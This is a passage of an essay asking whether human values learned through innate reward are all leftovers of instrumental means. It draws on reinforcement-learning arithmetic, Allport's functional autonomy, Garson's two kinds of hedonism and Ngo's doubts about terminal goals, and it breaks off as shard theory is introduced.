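# Are human values learned from innate reward all instrumental leftovers?

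## Reward, learned value and the argument that all values are leftovers

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward. An animal, a person or a computer program tries things, and the actions that led to a reward become more likely to be repeated. Psychologists began studying this in animals in the 1890s, computer scientists later gave it a mathematical theory, and neuroscientists now use that theory to describe parts of the brain. According to one argument based on reinforcement learning, genes set a few rewards, such as sweetness when one is hungry, and people learn everything else they care about from these. Friendship, honesty and love would then be things that people came to value because they led to reward, and still value as leftovers of that role.

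A girl's parents take her to her grandfather's flat every Sunday. She is shy of him at first. He gives her biscuits, lets her sit in his lap and plays a game with a tin of buttons, and after a few months she runs ahead to ring the bell. Years later he is too ill to bake or play, and she still wants to sit with him. If the biscuits and the warm lap taught her to love him, is her love a leftover of reward?

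Many psychologists once held a view close to the claim that all learned values are instrumental leftovers. *The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958) described the position common among psychologists and sociologists at the time, that hunger, thirst, elimination, pain and sex are the primary drives and every other motive, including love, is a secondary drive derived from them. On this view, a baby comes to love its mother because she relieves its hunger and pain. Harlow, an American psychologist who worked with monkeys, complained that theories of affection rested on observation, intuition and guesswork because hardly anyone had done experiments. A present-day version can draw on far more experiments and on exact mathematics, but judging it requires some vocabulary.

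### Means and ends

A person wants something instrumentally if she wants it only because she believes it will lead to something else she wants. She wants it terminally if she wants it for its own sake. Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality, illustrates the difference in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) with a trip to the supermarket. A man wants chocolate, so he wants to drive to the shop, so he wants to get into the car, so he puts his car keys in his pocket. Then he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the shop's chocolate. He takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza. He no longer wants the keys, the car or the drive, because he wanted each of them only to get the chocolate.

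Yudkowsky also states the distinction formally. Let U(o) be how much an agent wants the outcome o, and let P(o | a) be the probability she gives to that outcome if she takes action a. The expected utility of the action is the sum of U(o) × P(o | a) over all outcomes. Suppose a woman's sister has pneumonia, and the woman sets U at 1 if her sister lives and 0 if she dies. She puts the chance of survival at 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it, so giving penicillin scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3. If she is then persuaded that penicillin causes pneumonia, the probabilities swap and she tries to keep the drug away from her sister, but U stays the same. U represents terminal wants, while instrumental wants depend on both U and P and so change whenever the relevant beliefs change.

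This gives a rough test, which is to tell the girl that the biscuits have run out for good. If she loses interest in Sundays, she wanted to go for the biscuits. If she still wants to go, she wants something else, perhaps her grandfather himself or the buttons.

Real wants rarely divide neatly into means and ends. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026), a psychologist's review of how people acquire ends, gives the example of someone who runs both for enjoyment and for her health, which makes running both an end and a means for her. Yudkowsky suspects that the brain does not clearly mark the difference: "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same sort of belief to a person who holds both, even if she holds one only because of the other. *Terminal Value*, JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek's entry in an AI researchers' wiki, goes further and states that nobody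 knows whether humans have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones. This doubt affects any claim that a means has turned into an end, because whoever makes the claim has to be able to tell the two apart.

### Reward and state value

Reward, in the technical sense, is a signal in a brain or a training program that strengthens whatever led up to it. When the girl eats a biscuit, the reward is the signal that circuitry in her brain sends when it detects sweetness while she is hungry, not the biscuit itself. This signal is also different from pleasure. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) draws on research by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who found that wanting and liking involve distinct processes in the brain, so a person can crave something she does not enjoy.

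A reward is innate when genes lay down the circuitry that produces it. Rigoli lists food, water, sexual partners and painful stimuli among the outcomes that virtually everyone finds innately rewarding or aversive. Their value depends on the state of the body. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review, notes that water is worth more to the thirsty. Sotala gives an evolutionary reason for such signals. No organism can observe its own genetic fitness, roughly its effect on the survival and offspring of itself and its relatives, so none can learn to pursue it directly. Evolution could only favour animals whose reward circuits responded to things that had tended to raise fitness in the past.

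Most of what people do brings no reward at that moment. Ringing a doorbell does not taste of anything. To choose well, a learner needs an estimate of what a situation leads to, and in reinforcement learning this quantity is the value of the state. The word is awkward here, because a person's values are the things she cares about and steers toward, so "state value" is the safer name. The state value of a situation s is the reward that the learner can expect from s onward, with later rewards counting for less:

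V(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

R₁ is the reward on the next step, R₂ the reward on the step after that, and so on. E stands for the average over everything that may happen from s onward, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, is the discount. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 adds 10 to the state value if it comes as R₁, 9 as R₂ and 8.1 as R₃. State value also depends on how the learner behaves. A kitchen with a biscuit tin on a high shelf has a higher state value for a child who fetches a chair to reach it than for one who does not.

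A situation can thus bring no reward and still have a high state value, which closely resembles being valuable as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) explicitly equates the two. It discusses AI systems that infer people's goals from their choices, and uses a reward function to represent what a person wants as an end and state value to represent what she wants as a means. In the paper's example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that sees only her choice cannot tell whether to cook vegetables more often or look for a healthier ice cream.

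Marklund and his colleagues define reward in their model as what the person ultimately wants. In a real brain, the two may not be the same. The girl's reward signal comes from circuits she has never heard of, and it strengthens her habits and thoughts whether or not she wants the signal, or the sweetness that triggered it, as an end. Equating reward with ends and state value with means in a living person therefore needs a separate argument.

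### Working a value out and looking it up

A learner can estimate a state's value by planning. Rigoli describes a planner as combining beliefs about what leads to what with a number for how desirable each outcome is. In his example, a person in a kitchen believes that opening the fridge leads to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. The chocolate is worth 10 to her and the fridge itself 0, so opening the fridge is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If chocolate starts to make her feel sick, she replaces the 10 with 0, and the value of opening the fridge also falls to 0.

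She can also skip the sum and use a cached value, a stored estimate of a thing's worth, without recomputing what the thing leads to. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, describe caching as attaching to a situation or an action a single number that sums up its long-run worth. A 9 stored for the fridge door doesn't record whether it came from chocolate or cheese. The number is therefore quick to use but slow to correct, since news about chocolate can change it only through further experience with the fridge.

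Planning many steps ahead means following many branching possibilities, which takes time and memory and invites mistakes. Daw and his colleagues propose that the brain uses both planning and caching, and acts on whichever estimate is less uncertain. In their model, planning is centred on the prefrontal cortex and caching on the dorsolateral striatum, a deep brain region that helps control habits. In their simulations, the planned estimates were more certain early in training, because each new experience could be applied at once to every step of the task. The cached estimates became more certain after long training on a simple task, for an action that did not lead directly to the reward. They built the model to explain experiments in which researchers spoil a reward after training and watch whether a rat keeps working for it.

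### A light, a tone and some juice

The difference between caching and planning is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose that a light comes on and, a second later, a thirsty woman gets a sip of juice worth 10. Let V be the cached value of the light and R the reward on a given trial. After each trial she corrects V by a fraction α (alpha) of her error:

V becomes V + α(R − V)

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Rigoli uses it to explain how a neutral stimulus gains value. If α is 0.5 and V starts at 0, the first sip raises V to 0 + 0.5(10 − 0) = 5, the second to 5 + 0.5(10 − 5) = 7.5 and the third to 7.5 + 0.5(10 − 7.5) = 8.75. Each sip closes half of the remaining gap, so V approaches 10, and she learns less each time because the juice surprises her less.

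In the full rule, all the cues present on a trial share one prediction. Suppose V has reached 10 and a bell now starts to ring whenever the light comes on. The light and bell together predict 10 and the juice is worth 10, so the error is 0 and the bell gains no value, however often it rings. Psychologists call this blocking. It is a simple case of credit assignment, the process that determines which earlier thoughts and actions a reward strengthens. Suppose the girl's grandfather buys a new cardigan in the second year of her visits, and from then on he wears it whenever he gives her biscuits. She already expects the biscuits from him, so by this rule she has no reason to become attached to the cardigan.

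After the third good sip, the woman drinks some juice with the light off and finds that it has gone flat and is worth 0 to her. If she plans, she rates the light at 0 before she sees it again, because she knows that it leads only to flat juice. The cached value is still 8.75, because she has not yet seen the light followed by flat juice. On the next trial the light comes on, flat juice follows, and V drops to 8.75 + 0.5(0 − 8.75), which is about 4.4. After one more trial it is about 2.2.

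| Moment | Planned value of the light | Cached value of the light |
|---|---|---|
| After three good sips | 10 | 8.75 |
| Juice spoiled, light not yet seen again | 0 | 8.75 |
| After one trial with spoiled juice | 0 | 4.4 |
| After two trials with spoiled juice | 0 | 2.2 |
| After any number of trials, if learning stopped when the juice went bad | 0 | 8.75 |

With learning switched off, α is 0 and the cached value never falls. The light can therefore keep its value after the juice has lost its own, for a trial or two if learning continues and permanently if it doesn't. While the light's value stays well above 0, a woman who acts on the cached value will go out of her way to see the light even when no juice worth having follows. To an onlooker, she seems to want the light for its own sake. She may, or she may be acting on an outdated estimate of juice that a few more trials would correct,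 and the numbers are the same in both cases.

Worth also spreads backward. Return to the moment when the light stands at 8.75 and the juice is still good, and sound a tone shortly before the light. No juice comes between the tone and the light, so a rule that counted only the reward on the very next step would leave the tone at 0. Temporal-difference learning, a later method from computer science, also counts the estimated worth of the situation that comes next. If s′ is the situation that follows s, then

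V(s) becomes V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learner uses her own estimate for s′ as a stand-in for rewards that have not arrived yet. Suppose α is still 0.5 and, for simplicity, γ is 1. On the first trial, the tone's value rises from 0 to half of 8.75, about 4.4, and the sip that follows raises the light's value to 9.4. On the second trial, the tone reaches 6.9 and the light 9.7. On the third, they reach 8.3 and 9.8. The tone is now worth nearly as much as the juice, though juice has never directly followed it.

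Animals and people behave in ways that fit this picture. Ivan Pavlov described a dog that had learned to salivate at a metronome because food followed it. His assistant then showed the dog a black square just before the metronome, without food, and within ten trials the dog salivated at the square. Sotala gives a human example that involves fear instead of food. A person who is afraid of snakes turns down trips to the zoo, then grows anxious about any occasion on which someone might invite her, and then about whatever might lead to such an occasion. The response of dopamine neurons also moves from a reward to the stimuli that predict it. Daw and his colleagues regard temporal-difference learning as a compelling account of that activity.

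A longer chain also slows correction. If the juice is spoiled again and the woman sees the light twice without the tone, each time followed by flat juice, the light's value falls from 9.8 to 4.9 and then to 2.5, while the tone's value stays at 8.3. The tone's value falls to 5.4 only when the tone next sounds and the light, now worth less, follows it. *Dissociable functions of reward inference in the lateral prefrontal cortex*, a neuroscience paper, describes the same pattern for a chain of three cues. When the last cue switches from a large reward to a small one, a caching learner still expects the large reward from the first cue, whereas a planner traces the chain and changes her forecast immediately. If human values are cached in this way, those many links away from an innate reward could be slow to change when that reward stops.

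### The argument in four premises

Sotala tries to explain how the brain could get from storing a number for a tone to valuing love or honesty. He suggests that human values are concepts which people form over situations that have brought them reward, and that people then value both the concepts and the situations for their own sake. He thinks the brain may store at least part of the state value in the good or bad feeling that comes with a concept. The girl has had hundreds of different rewarding moments in her grandfather's flat, and he is the common element. On Sotala's proposal, her concept of him would come to carry a warm feeling that no longer depends on getting a biscuit.

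Rigoli offers a guess about more abstract values. A woman might win approval for going to religious services, for wearing traditional clothes and for deferring to her parents. Her brain may generalize from these to "respecting tradition", which she then pursues in situations where nobody has ever rewarded her for it. He calls the idea speculative and says nobody has tested it. The essay *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* presents the same outlook more broadly, and credits the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes with the claim that reward is a signal from which people learn their values.

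From here it takes only a few steps to the conclusion that everything people care about is a leftover:

1. People learn all their values by reinforcement from innate reward.
2. Whatever a person learns in this way, she acquired because it led to reward.
3. Whatever a person acquired because it led to something was a means to that thing.
4. A former means that a person now holds for its own sake is a leftover.

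Therefore all human values are leftovers.

According to the argument, the girl learned to love her grandfather through reinforcement, so she acquired the love because it led to sweetness, warmth and play. Her love was therefore a means to these, and since she now loves him for himself, it is a leftover. The argument also needs the unstated assumption that people now hold the values in question for their own sake. If someone cares about money only for what it buys, that value is still a means, not a leftover. Most people would grant the assumption for love and honesty.

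Three words in the claim need testing: "instrumental", "leftover" and "all". Premise 3 introduces "instrumental". The "because" in premise 2 is causal, meaning that reward strengthened whatever had led up to it. But calling something a means usually implies that somebody was seeking an end. In a parallel case from evolution, JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek write that friendship, love and curiosity were once instrumental to genetic fitness and have since become terminal values, though humans do not have fitness as a goal. If they are right, a value can serve an end that the people who hold it do not share. So it matters whether the girl ever sought reward or whether reward only shaped what she did.

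"Leftover", in premise 4, suggests a value that has outlasted the purpose it served. The cached value of the light persisted after the juice lost its worth, but with learning switched on, it fell to a quarter of its earlier level after two trials. Human attachments might fade in the same way once reward stops, or they might hold steady for decades. Only evidence about people and animals can settle which. The word also has more than one sense, and a value can be a leftover in one sense but not another.

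The claim that all values are leftovers depends on premise 1, which a single value with a different origin would refute. Rigoli describes a possible exception, since he thinks that people adopt some of their ends by imitating others who pursue them. He also thinks that the motive to bond with other people is innate. If so, the girl may have been disposed to grow fond of her grandfather before he first opened the biscuit tin.

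## Four things "leftover of reward" can mean

Suppose biscuits, a warm lap and a game with buttons did teach the girl to love her grandfather. Someone who calls her love a leftover of reward could mean that she loves him for what she gets from him, that she came to love him because of what she got, that her love would fade if the rewards stopped, or that it has lasted even though they have stopped. One of these can be true while others are false, and each needs different evidence.

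### Four relations and their tests

A value is *reward-directed* if a person holds it because she believes it will bring her reward or pleasure. Hardly anyone has beliefs about signals in her own brain, so in practice the belief will be about pleasure, comfort or a treat. We can test for this as we would for any means, by changing the belief, but the change has to cover every pleasure she expects, not just the biscuits. If the girl loses all wish to go once her mother convinces her that the visit will only upset her, the wish was reward-directed.

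A value is *reward-formed* if she acquired it because it led to reward, whatever she believed about it. The test is whether she would have come to love her grandfather if the visits had brought her no reward of any kind. Imagining the visits without biscuits isn't enough, because he might have won her over with songs instead, even if the biscuits are what actually led her to love him. We can't rerun her childhood, so the evidence has to come from comparing people or animals with different histories.

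A value is *reward-sustained* if the girl holds it only as long as reward keeps supporting it. To test whether her love for her grandfather is reward-sustained, we would have to remove the reward for years while she kept seeing him. The contact matters because a learned value may last only because nothing has corrected it. In the juice example, the tone kept its value of 8.3 after the juice went bad, as long as the tone did not sound. If the girl moves abroad and still loves her grandfather ten years later, we can't tell from that alone whether her love needs reward.

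A value is *reward-outlasting* if a person still holds it after the reward that formed it has gone or lost its worth. The test is the same long withdrawal, but this time the value must survive it. We must also show that the lost reward formed the value, and specify which reward we mean. For example, the girl's love for her grandfather may outlast the biscuits but from then on depend on his jokes. It is then reward-outlasting for the biscuits and reward-sustained for the jokes. Her love has outlasted reward altogether only if it survives the loss of every reward he brings her.

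An ordinary desire can have one of these relations to reward and lack another. A man who has never tasted a mango may buy one because a friend tells him it is sweet. His wish for it is reward-directed, but no mango has ever rewarded him. The girl's love may be reward-formed without being reward-directed if the biscuits strengthened it while she was thinking about buttons.

The first two premises of the argument from innate reward amount to the claim that all human values are reward-formed. Calling the values instrumental suggests that they are, or once were, reward-directed, and calling them leftovers suggests that they are reward-outlasting, but neither follows from their being reward-formed.

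### Leftovers in the strict sense

In the strict sense, an instrumental leftover is a value that began as a means to an end the person had. She first wanted the thing because she believed it would bring about that end, and her wanting it no longer depends on that belief.

Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, describes a student who takes up a subject because his college requires it, because it pleases his parents or because the class meets at a convenient hour, and who becomes absorbed in it, perhaps for life. If he chose the class for its convenient hour, he would have dropped it in the first week on hearing that it had moved to eight in the morning, but years later he would get up at five to study the subject. His interest is a strict leftover because losing the convenient hour would have made him quit at first but no longer would.

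Either fact can be missing. If the subject interested him from the first lecture and he never cared about the hour, his interest was never a means, so it can't be a leftover of one. If he still goes only to please his parents, the subject is still a means.

A reward-formed value need not meet either condition. Reward could have strengthened the girl's fondness for her grandfather before she was old enough to think that being fond of him would get her biscuits. Conversely, a strict leftover need not come from reward in any interesting way, as with the student, whose original end was an easy timetable.

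A means can also persist after it starts to work against its original end. Allport's example is a good workman who once kept high standards for security or praise. When shoddy building is common, his standards may lose him money, but he still cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job. This is better evidence of a leftover than the student's case, because a man who cared about his standards only for the income would have lowered them.

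### Two kinds of hedonism

In 1780 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that nature had placed mankind under the governance of pain and pleasure. Many philosophers have taken him to mean that people ultimately want only pleasure and freedom from pain. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, argues that pleasure could instead govern people by determining which of their desires survive.

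Garson, a philosopher, separates means from ends much as Yudkowsky does, but calls terminal desires "ultimate". He adds that satisfying one desire can serve another either by causing its satisfaction or by being part of it, as health might be part of happiness. He counts a desire as instrumental only if serving another desire is the person's sole reason for it, so someone who runs both for enjoyment and for her health has an ultimate desire to run. Garson allows that a desire can change from instrumental to ultimate, which is what has happened to a strict leftover.

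According to what he calls inferential hedonism, people have ultimate desires only about their own pleasure and pain. If a woman wants her friend to recover from an illness, it is because she has inferred that the recovery will bring her pleasure. According to reinforcement hedonism, her ultimate desires can be about anything, including her friend's health, but each persists only because it is associated with pleasure, whether or not she knows it. If pleasure stands in for reward, inferential hedonists think that people's desires for everything except pleasure are reward-directed, while reinforcement hedonists think that all ultimate desires are reward-sustained.

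Reinforcement hedonism leaves open where desires come from. Garson compares a person's ultimate desires to a population under natural selection. Some may be inborn and others acquired; pleasure sustains some, and the rest die out. So a desire could be reward-sustained without being reward-formed. For example, a baby might be born wanting company and lose that desire if company never pleased it.

People also keep desires that they never satisfy. Garson imagines a monk who wants sex all his life and never has it. If only satisfaction brought pleasure, reinforcement hedonism would predict that the desire fades. Garson answers that the monk enjoys imagining its satisfaction, and that this pleasure is enough to sustain the desire. Similarly, a man may keep wanting revenge because he enjoys imagining it, even though he knows he would probably not enjoy taking it. This is hard for an inferential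 hedonist to explain, because the man wants something he does not expect to enjoy.

The appeal to imagination raises a problem, though, because one likely reason the monk enjoys the thought of sex is that he wants it. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman whom Garson quotes, argued in the 1720s that people get pleasure from things because they already have an appetite for them. If Butler is right about the monk, the desire produces the pleasure that maintains it. Such a loop is possible, but the desire would then largely sustain itself rather than depend on reward from outside.

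Garson argues that inferential hedonism is probably false, using an argument by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson. Natural selection had to get parents to look after their children. It could have given them an ultimate desire for their children's welfare, or it could have given them an ultimate desire only for their own pleasure and made childcare pleasant. Both designs use beliefs and desires, so Sober and Wilson think that evolution could have reached either one and that they would take about the same energy to run. But a hedonistic parent would stop looking after her children if she stopped believing that it would please her, so that design is less reliable. The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that the belief might be so deeply embedded that no evidence could shift it. Garson answers that the hedonistic design would still have one more part that could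 fail, and that even a small difference in reliability can matter over a long time. He regards the argument as strong but not decisive, because selection does not always arrive at the better design.

The same argument seems to threaten Garson's own view. If a parent's desire for her child's welfare persists only while it is associated with pleasure, many sleepless nights could wear it away. Garson replies that Sober and Wilson could treat the two designs as needing equal resources only because both used the same mental machinery. Reinforcement by pleasure and reinforcement by something else would need different machinery, and nobody knows what resources each would require. This reply blocks the quick version of the objection, but the desire would still be just as fragile.

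Garson also considers the objection that a theory on which people can ultimately want other people's welfare should not be called hedonism. He thinks it should, because on this theory a desire would disappear if its link with pleasure broke. Another objection is that the theory is trivial, because if "pleasure" just means whatever reinforces desires, then pleasure reinforces them all by definition. Garson grants that this has some merit, since he has no precise definition of pleasure and expects neuroscience to supply one. But he thinks the theory could turn out to be false. He points to Berridge's hypothesis that repeated drug use sensitizes a dopamine pathway, so that addicts go on wanting the drug long after the pleasure has faded. If so, a desire might grow stronger without pleasure reinforcing it.

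The hardest objection to the claim that only pleasure maintains desires is that other mechanisms might do so too. Garson says he has no argument to rule them out and that the question is empirical. He cites the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson's theory that pleasure and pain adjust how much an animal values its goals, but admits that an inferential hedonist could explain the same findings. There is therefore a good case that pleasure helps maintain human desires, but no strong case that it alone does.

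Garson writes about pleasure, which is different from a reward signal. He notes that his theory would be in trouble if dopamine signals caused both pleasure and the strengthening of desires, while the pleasure itself strengthened nothing. Reinforcement hedonism would then be false, but all human values could still be reward-sustained, because the dopamine signals would strengthen the desires. Evidence about what people enjoy therefore cannot settle whether reward maintains their values.

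His distinction is still useful because it shows how a desire can be both ultimate and dependent. Suppose a woman wants her friend to get well, and would turn down a pill that gave her the same joy while the friend stayed ill. She wants the recovery for its own sake. But suppose the desire lasts only because her friend's good days delight her, and would fade after some years without any. Her desire is then both ultimate and reward-sustained, and it isn't a leftover, because the reward has never stopped. If reinforcement hedonism were true, people would value things as ends in themselves, but would keep valuing them only if they continued to get pleasure from them. Anyone calling those values leftovers would have to show that the pleasure had stopped.

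### Motives that outlive their origins

Allport thought most adult motives had indeed lost their original support. He was writing against psychologists who traced every motive to a few instincts or drives. William McDougall, for instance, held that a keen collector of bric-a-brac, a kindly old philanthropist and the mother of a large family all draw their energy from the parental instinct. Allport agreed that adult motives have origins, possibly in instincts and more probably in the bodily tensions of infancy, but he denied that the motives still depend on those origins: "Whatever bond remains, is historical, not functional." He wrote that a tree grows from a seed, but the seed no longer feeds the tree. He called this independence functional autonomy.

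His examples come mostly from everyday life. A sailor comes to love the sea while struggling to earn a living, and still craves it after he becomes a wealthy banker. A musician masters her instrument because someone sneered at her playing, and still loves it when no one would dare to sneer. A businessman who has all the money he needs works himself into ill health for the sake of his plans. A young woman has a child she did not want and looks after it at first because she fears the neighbours and the law, or hopes for support in old age. In time she comes to love the child, and decades later she stands by him even though he is a criminal who drains her savings.

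Allport also cited experiments, several of them on rats. Some rats that had learned a habit only while hungry kept performing it when full. Others kept taking a long path for a time after they had learned a shorter one. In another study, an experimenter twice put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, which made the rats scratch and clean their ears. A month after the experiment began, the ears showed no irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning them far more than untreated rats did. Factory workers who had sped up for special incentives also kept the faster pace after the incentives ended.

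These results show that behaviour can persist for weeks after its first cause has gone, but not that it can persist for decades. Allport notes that the scratching study does not establish whether the habit was permanent. A persistent habit is also not the same as a value, since a rat that keeps cleaning its ears may not care whether they are clean. The everyday examples concern things people care about for much of their lives, but Allport offers them as common knowledge and had no way of checking what other rewards the banker or the mother was getting.

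McDougall raised a different difficulty. The psychologist Robert Woodworth had already proposed that a routine which begins as a means can become a drive in its own right. McDougall asked why, in that case, the best-practised routines don't become the strongest drives, since people walk, talk and dress every day, usually for some further purpose. Allport replied that a skill motivates people in itself only while they are still imperfect at it. Toddlers walk for the sake of walking because they are still learning, whereas adults walk to get somewhere. On his account, art, science and love continue to motivate people because nobody ever completes them.

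This answers McDougall's point about walking, and it explains why most means do not turn into ends. But almost any lasting interest is incomplete, since a workman can always improve his skill and a businessman can always enlarge his firm. Unless Allport can say beforehand which incomplete activities will become ends, he can explain any case after the event but predict very few.

### Hidden rewards

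A critic can accept all of Allport's stories and still deny that the motives sustain themselves, because another reward that Allport overlooked may have replaced the first. Allport discusses an early version of this reply, in which an angler who has always fished on warm June days longs to go fishing whenever he feels warm air or glances at the calendar in his city home. Allport objects that such chance triggers cannot explain why an interest persists despite obstacles, or why a person seeks out things that will feed it.

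Brown's psychology textbook *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961) gives a fuller account of how a hidden reward might work. He argues that people want money because they have learned to be anxious without it: "One does not learn to have a drive for money." A small child gets hurt after hearing "Look out!" so often that warnings alone come to frighten her. Her parents then warn her about not having money. They tell her that the conductor will throw her off the train if she cannot pay the fare, and that there may be nothing to eat if the money runs out before the end of the month. Eventually, having no money makes her anxious by itself. Getting money relieves the anxiety, and the relief strengthens whatever she did to get it. Being broke is relative, so a multimillionaire down to his last million may be as distressed as a professor with twenty-five dollars in the bank.

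Brown thinks money may also become rewarding because people exchange it for food, much as chimpanzees in the 1930s worked for poker chips they could trade for raisins. He suggests that similar anxieties drive people to pursue prestige, affection and power. If he is right, a miser who never spends a penny still gets a little relief from every coin he puts away, so his love of money is reward-sustained.

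Brown's explanation leaves open what maintains the anxiety. The miser's parents stopped warning him long ago, and he has been safe from hunger for forty years. If the fear has survived without further warnings or hardship, Brown has explained one apparent leftover with another. A behaviourist can plausibly answer that the miser has never let his money run out, so he has never had the chance to learn that he would come to no harm. The fear would then persist because nothing has corrected it, like the value of the tone that did not sound.

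The dispute also depends on what functional autonomy means. In 1937 Allport described adult motives as self-sustaining, which they would not be if they depended on constant hidden relief. In an encyclopedia entry, Tarabay and Teunisse (2020) quote his 1961 definition, under which an acquired motive is autonomous if the tensions now involved are of a different kind from those it grew out of. A miser who first saved out of hunger and now saves out of anxiety would qualify. The later definition is easier to defend but claims less, since it requires only that a motive has outlasted its first support, and the motive may now depend on another.

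Testing the critics' reply requires naming the hidden reward and removing it. A therapist could try to cure the miser's dread of poverty, for example. If he then lost interest in his gold, Brown's explanation would gain considerable support, but if he still counted it every night, some other explanation would be needed. A critic who answers every such failure by supposing another hidden reward is no longer making a claim that evidence could overturn. Garson's pleasures of imagination are especially hard to rule out this way, because nobody can stop the miser from daydreaming about his gold.

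### Four hard cases

The tests give mixed results for the miser, the sailor, the mother and a drug user who craves the drug without enjoying it. The results in the table are based on the assumptions that the first three began as Allport supposes and that the drug user first took the drug to feel good.

| Case | Reward-directed now? | Reward-formed? | Reward-sustained? | Reward-outlasting? | Strict leftover? |
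|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miser's love of money | Only if he hoards for the comfort he expects | Yes, by the food and safety that thrift secured | Perhaps, by relief from anxiety | Yes, as regards food and safety | Yes, if he no longer saves to be safe |
| Retired sailor's longing for the sea | Only if he wants the pleasure of being there | Yes, by what his wages bought | Perhaps, by daydreams | Yes as regards wages, but he has lived away from the sea | Doubtful, since the job was the means |
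| Mother's love for a son who ruins her | No, if she expects only grief from him | Perhaps, though part of it may be innate | Unknown | Yes, as regards approval and security | Tending him, yes; loving him, doubtful |
| Drug craving without enjoyment | No, if she expects no pleasure | Yes, by the drug's early effects | Not by pleasure; perhaps by a reward signal | Yes, as regards pleasure | Yes |

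The sailor's longing may fail the strict test for a leftover, though it resembles a textbook case. He went to sea to earn a living, so his job was a means to food. The sea was there while he earned his pay, and Allport describes it as a stimulus that became associated with eating. If the sailor never wanted the sea in order to eat, his love of it was formed by reward but was never instrumental. His years as a banker are also weaker evidence than they seem. A behaviourist would point out that he hasn't spent them on deck without pay, so his longing has had little opportunity to fade.

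There is a similar gap in the mother's case. She fed and washed her baby to avoid the neighbours' blame. If she now fed and washed him for no further reason, that would be a strict leftover. But she came to love her son, and her means of avoiding blame was the care, not the son himself. She did want him partly as a means early on, when she hoped he would support her in old age. Her love has clearly outlasted that hope. It is harder to say whether it has outlasted every reward, since she may feel relief each time he comes home safe.

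The drug user fits the strict sense best. She took the drug because she believed it would make her feel good, and she now craves it whether or not it does. Even here there are doubts. Garson, citing Berridge, reports no well-documented case of someone who strongly wants something while believing that it will bring no pleasure at all. Some patients with Parkinson's disease come close. They compulsively want more of their medicine, L-DOPA, without greatly enjoying it, and may recognize this. Also, if the drug acts directly on the brain's reward signal, the craving has outlasted only the pleasure, because the drug still produces the signal.

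We can't tell whether a person endorses a value just from knowing that it is left over from reward. The best example of such a value is an addiction, which many addicts would gladly be rid of, but the mother would probably not want to lose her love for her son.

### Do means and ends differ in kind?

All of this assumes that means and ends are different kinds of things. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts this. He compares the distinction to one biologists might draw between instrumental genes, which help an organism reproduce, and terminal genes, which the organism passes down for their own sake. The biologists might count the genes for chlorophyll as terminal, because plants depend on them so heavily that they hardly ever change. They would even predict correctly that other plant genes tend to evolve in ways that help pass on the genes for chlorophyll.

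Yet there are no terminal genes. The genes for chlorophyll came early, and selection then favoured later genes that worked well with them. A replacement could in principle spread, but it is hard to change such old genes without disrupting everything that now depends on them. Ngo thinks human goals develop in much the same way. Children start with a few early values and find strategies for achieving them. Some of these strategies become goals, which lead to new strategies. We can then describe a person by saying which of her goals have power over which others and which would be easiest to replace, without calling any of them terminal. If that is right, the student's subject became harder to replace over time, but there was no moment when it stopped being a means and became an end.

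Ngo's picture fits some people well, but hardening is far from universal. Plenty of people work at a job for forty years without coming to love it, and some love singing from the first time they try it, even though they had no particular purpose in trying.

The best answer to his doubt is that beliefs affect means and ends differently. In Yudkowsky's supermarket example, the man stopped wanting his keys when he learned of the earthquake, but he still wanted chocolate. This difference does not depend on which wish came first or how many of his other habits rest on it. Genes have no beliefs, so a comparison with genes leaves out what separates the two wishes. The wish for the keys can also be mistaken if it rests on a false belief, whereas the liking for chocolate does not rest on any belief about the shop.

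This answer does not require a sharp boundary. A woman who eats spinach for her health might eat it half as often after hearing that it does her no good, because she also likes it a little. Someone else might accept the news and keep buying spinach for a month out of habit. Ngo is right that a goal can be entrenched to any degree, and that entrenchment can look like wanting a thing for its own sake. But a wish that depends only partly on a belief still depends on it. In his first week, the student would have dropped his class over an early start, but he would not now.

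## Whether reward was ever the end that learned values served

According to premise 3 of the argument from innate reward, whatever a person acquired because it led to something was a means to that thing. This is true of the student who picked his class because he believed its time would suit him. A baby who tastes something sweet has no such belief. The sugar sets off a reward signal and she learns from it, but she doesn't know she has a brain, let alone want a signal in it. If something can be a means only to an end that somebody has, nothing she learns this way is a means to reward.

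A defender of the premise can reply that the baby does have ends, such as milk, warmth and a dry nappy, and that later values may have begun as means to these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes an account by the philosopher Timothy Schroeder that shows what this would require. A young child wants a full stomach and a dry bottom for their own sake. If she notices that her mother's presence helps with both, she will want her mother there as a means. But if her mother's presence regularly comes before milk and dry nappies, reward learning will also tend to make her want her mother there for its own sake, whether or not she has noticed the connection.

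Two children could therefore come to love their mothers through identical feeds and nappy changes, even if only one of them ever worked out that her mother brings the milk. The other child never loved her mother as a means to anything, so Premise 3 does not hold in every case. It could still hold for most human values if most of them went through a stage in which the person wanted the thing for what it would bring. Whether they did depends on how reward builds a value.

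### From a reflex to a value for juice

In shard theory, the AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner describe how reward could build a value without ever being that value's goal. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre where Turner then worked, defines a shard as an influence on a person's decisions that past rewards formed and certain situations activate. Pope and Turner's main example is a baby's liking for juice.

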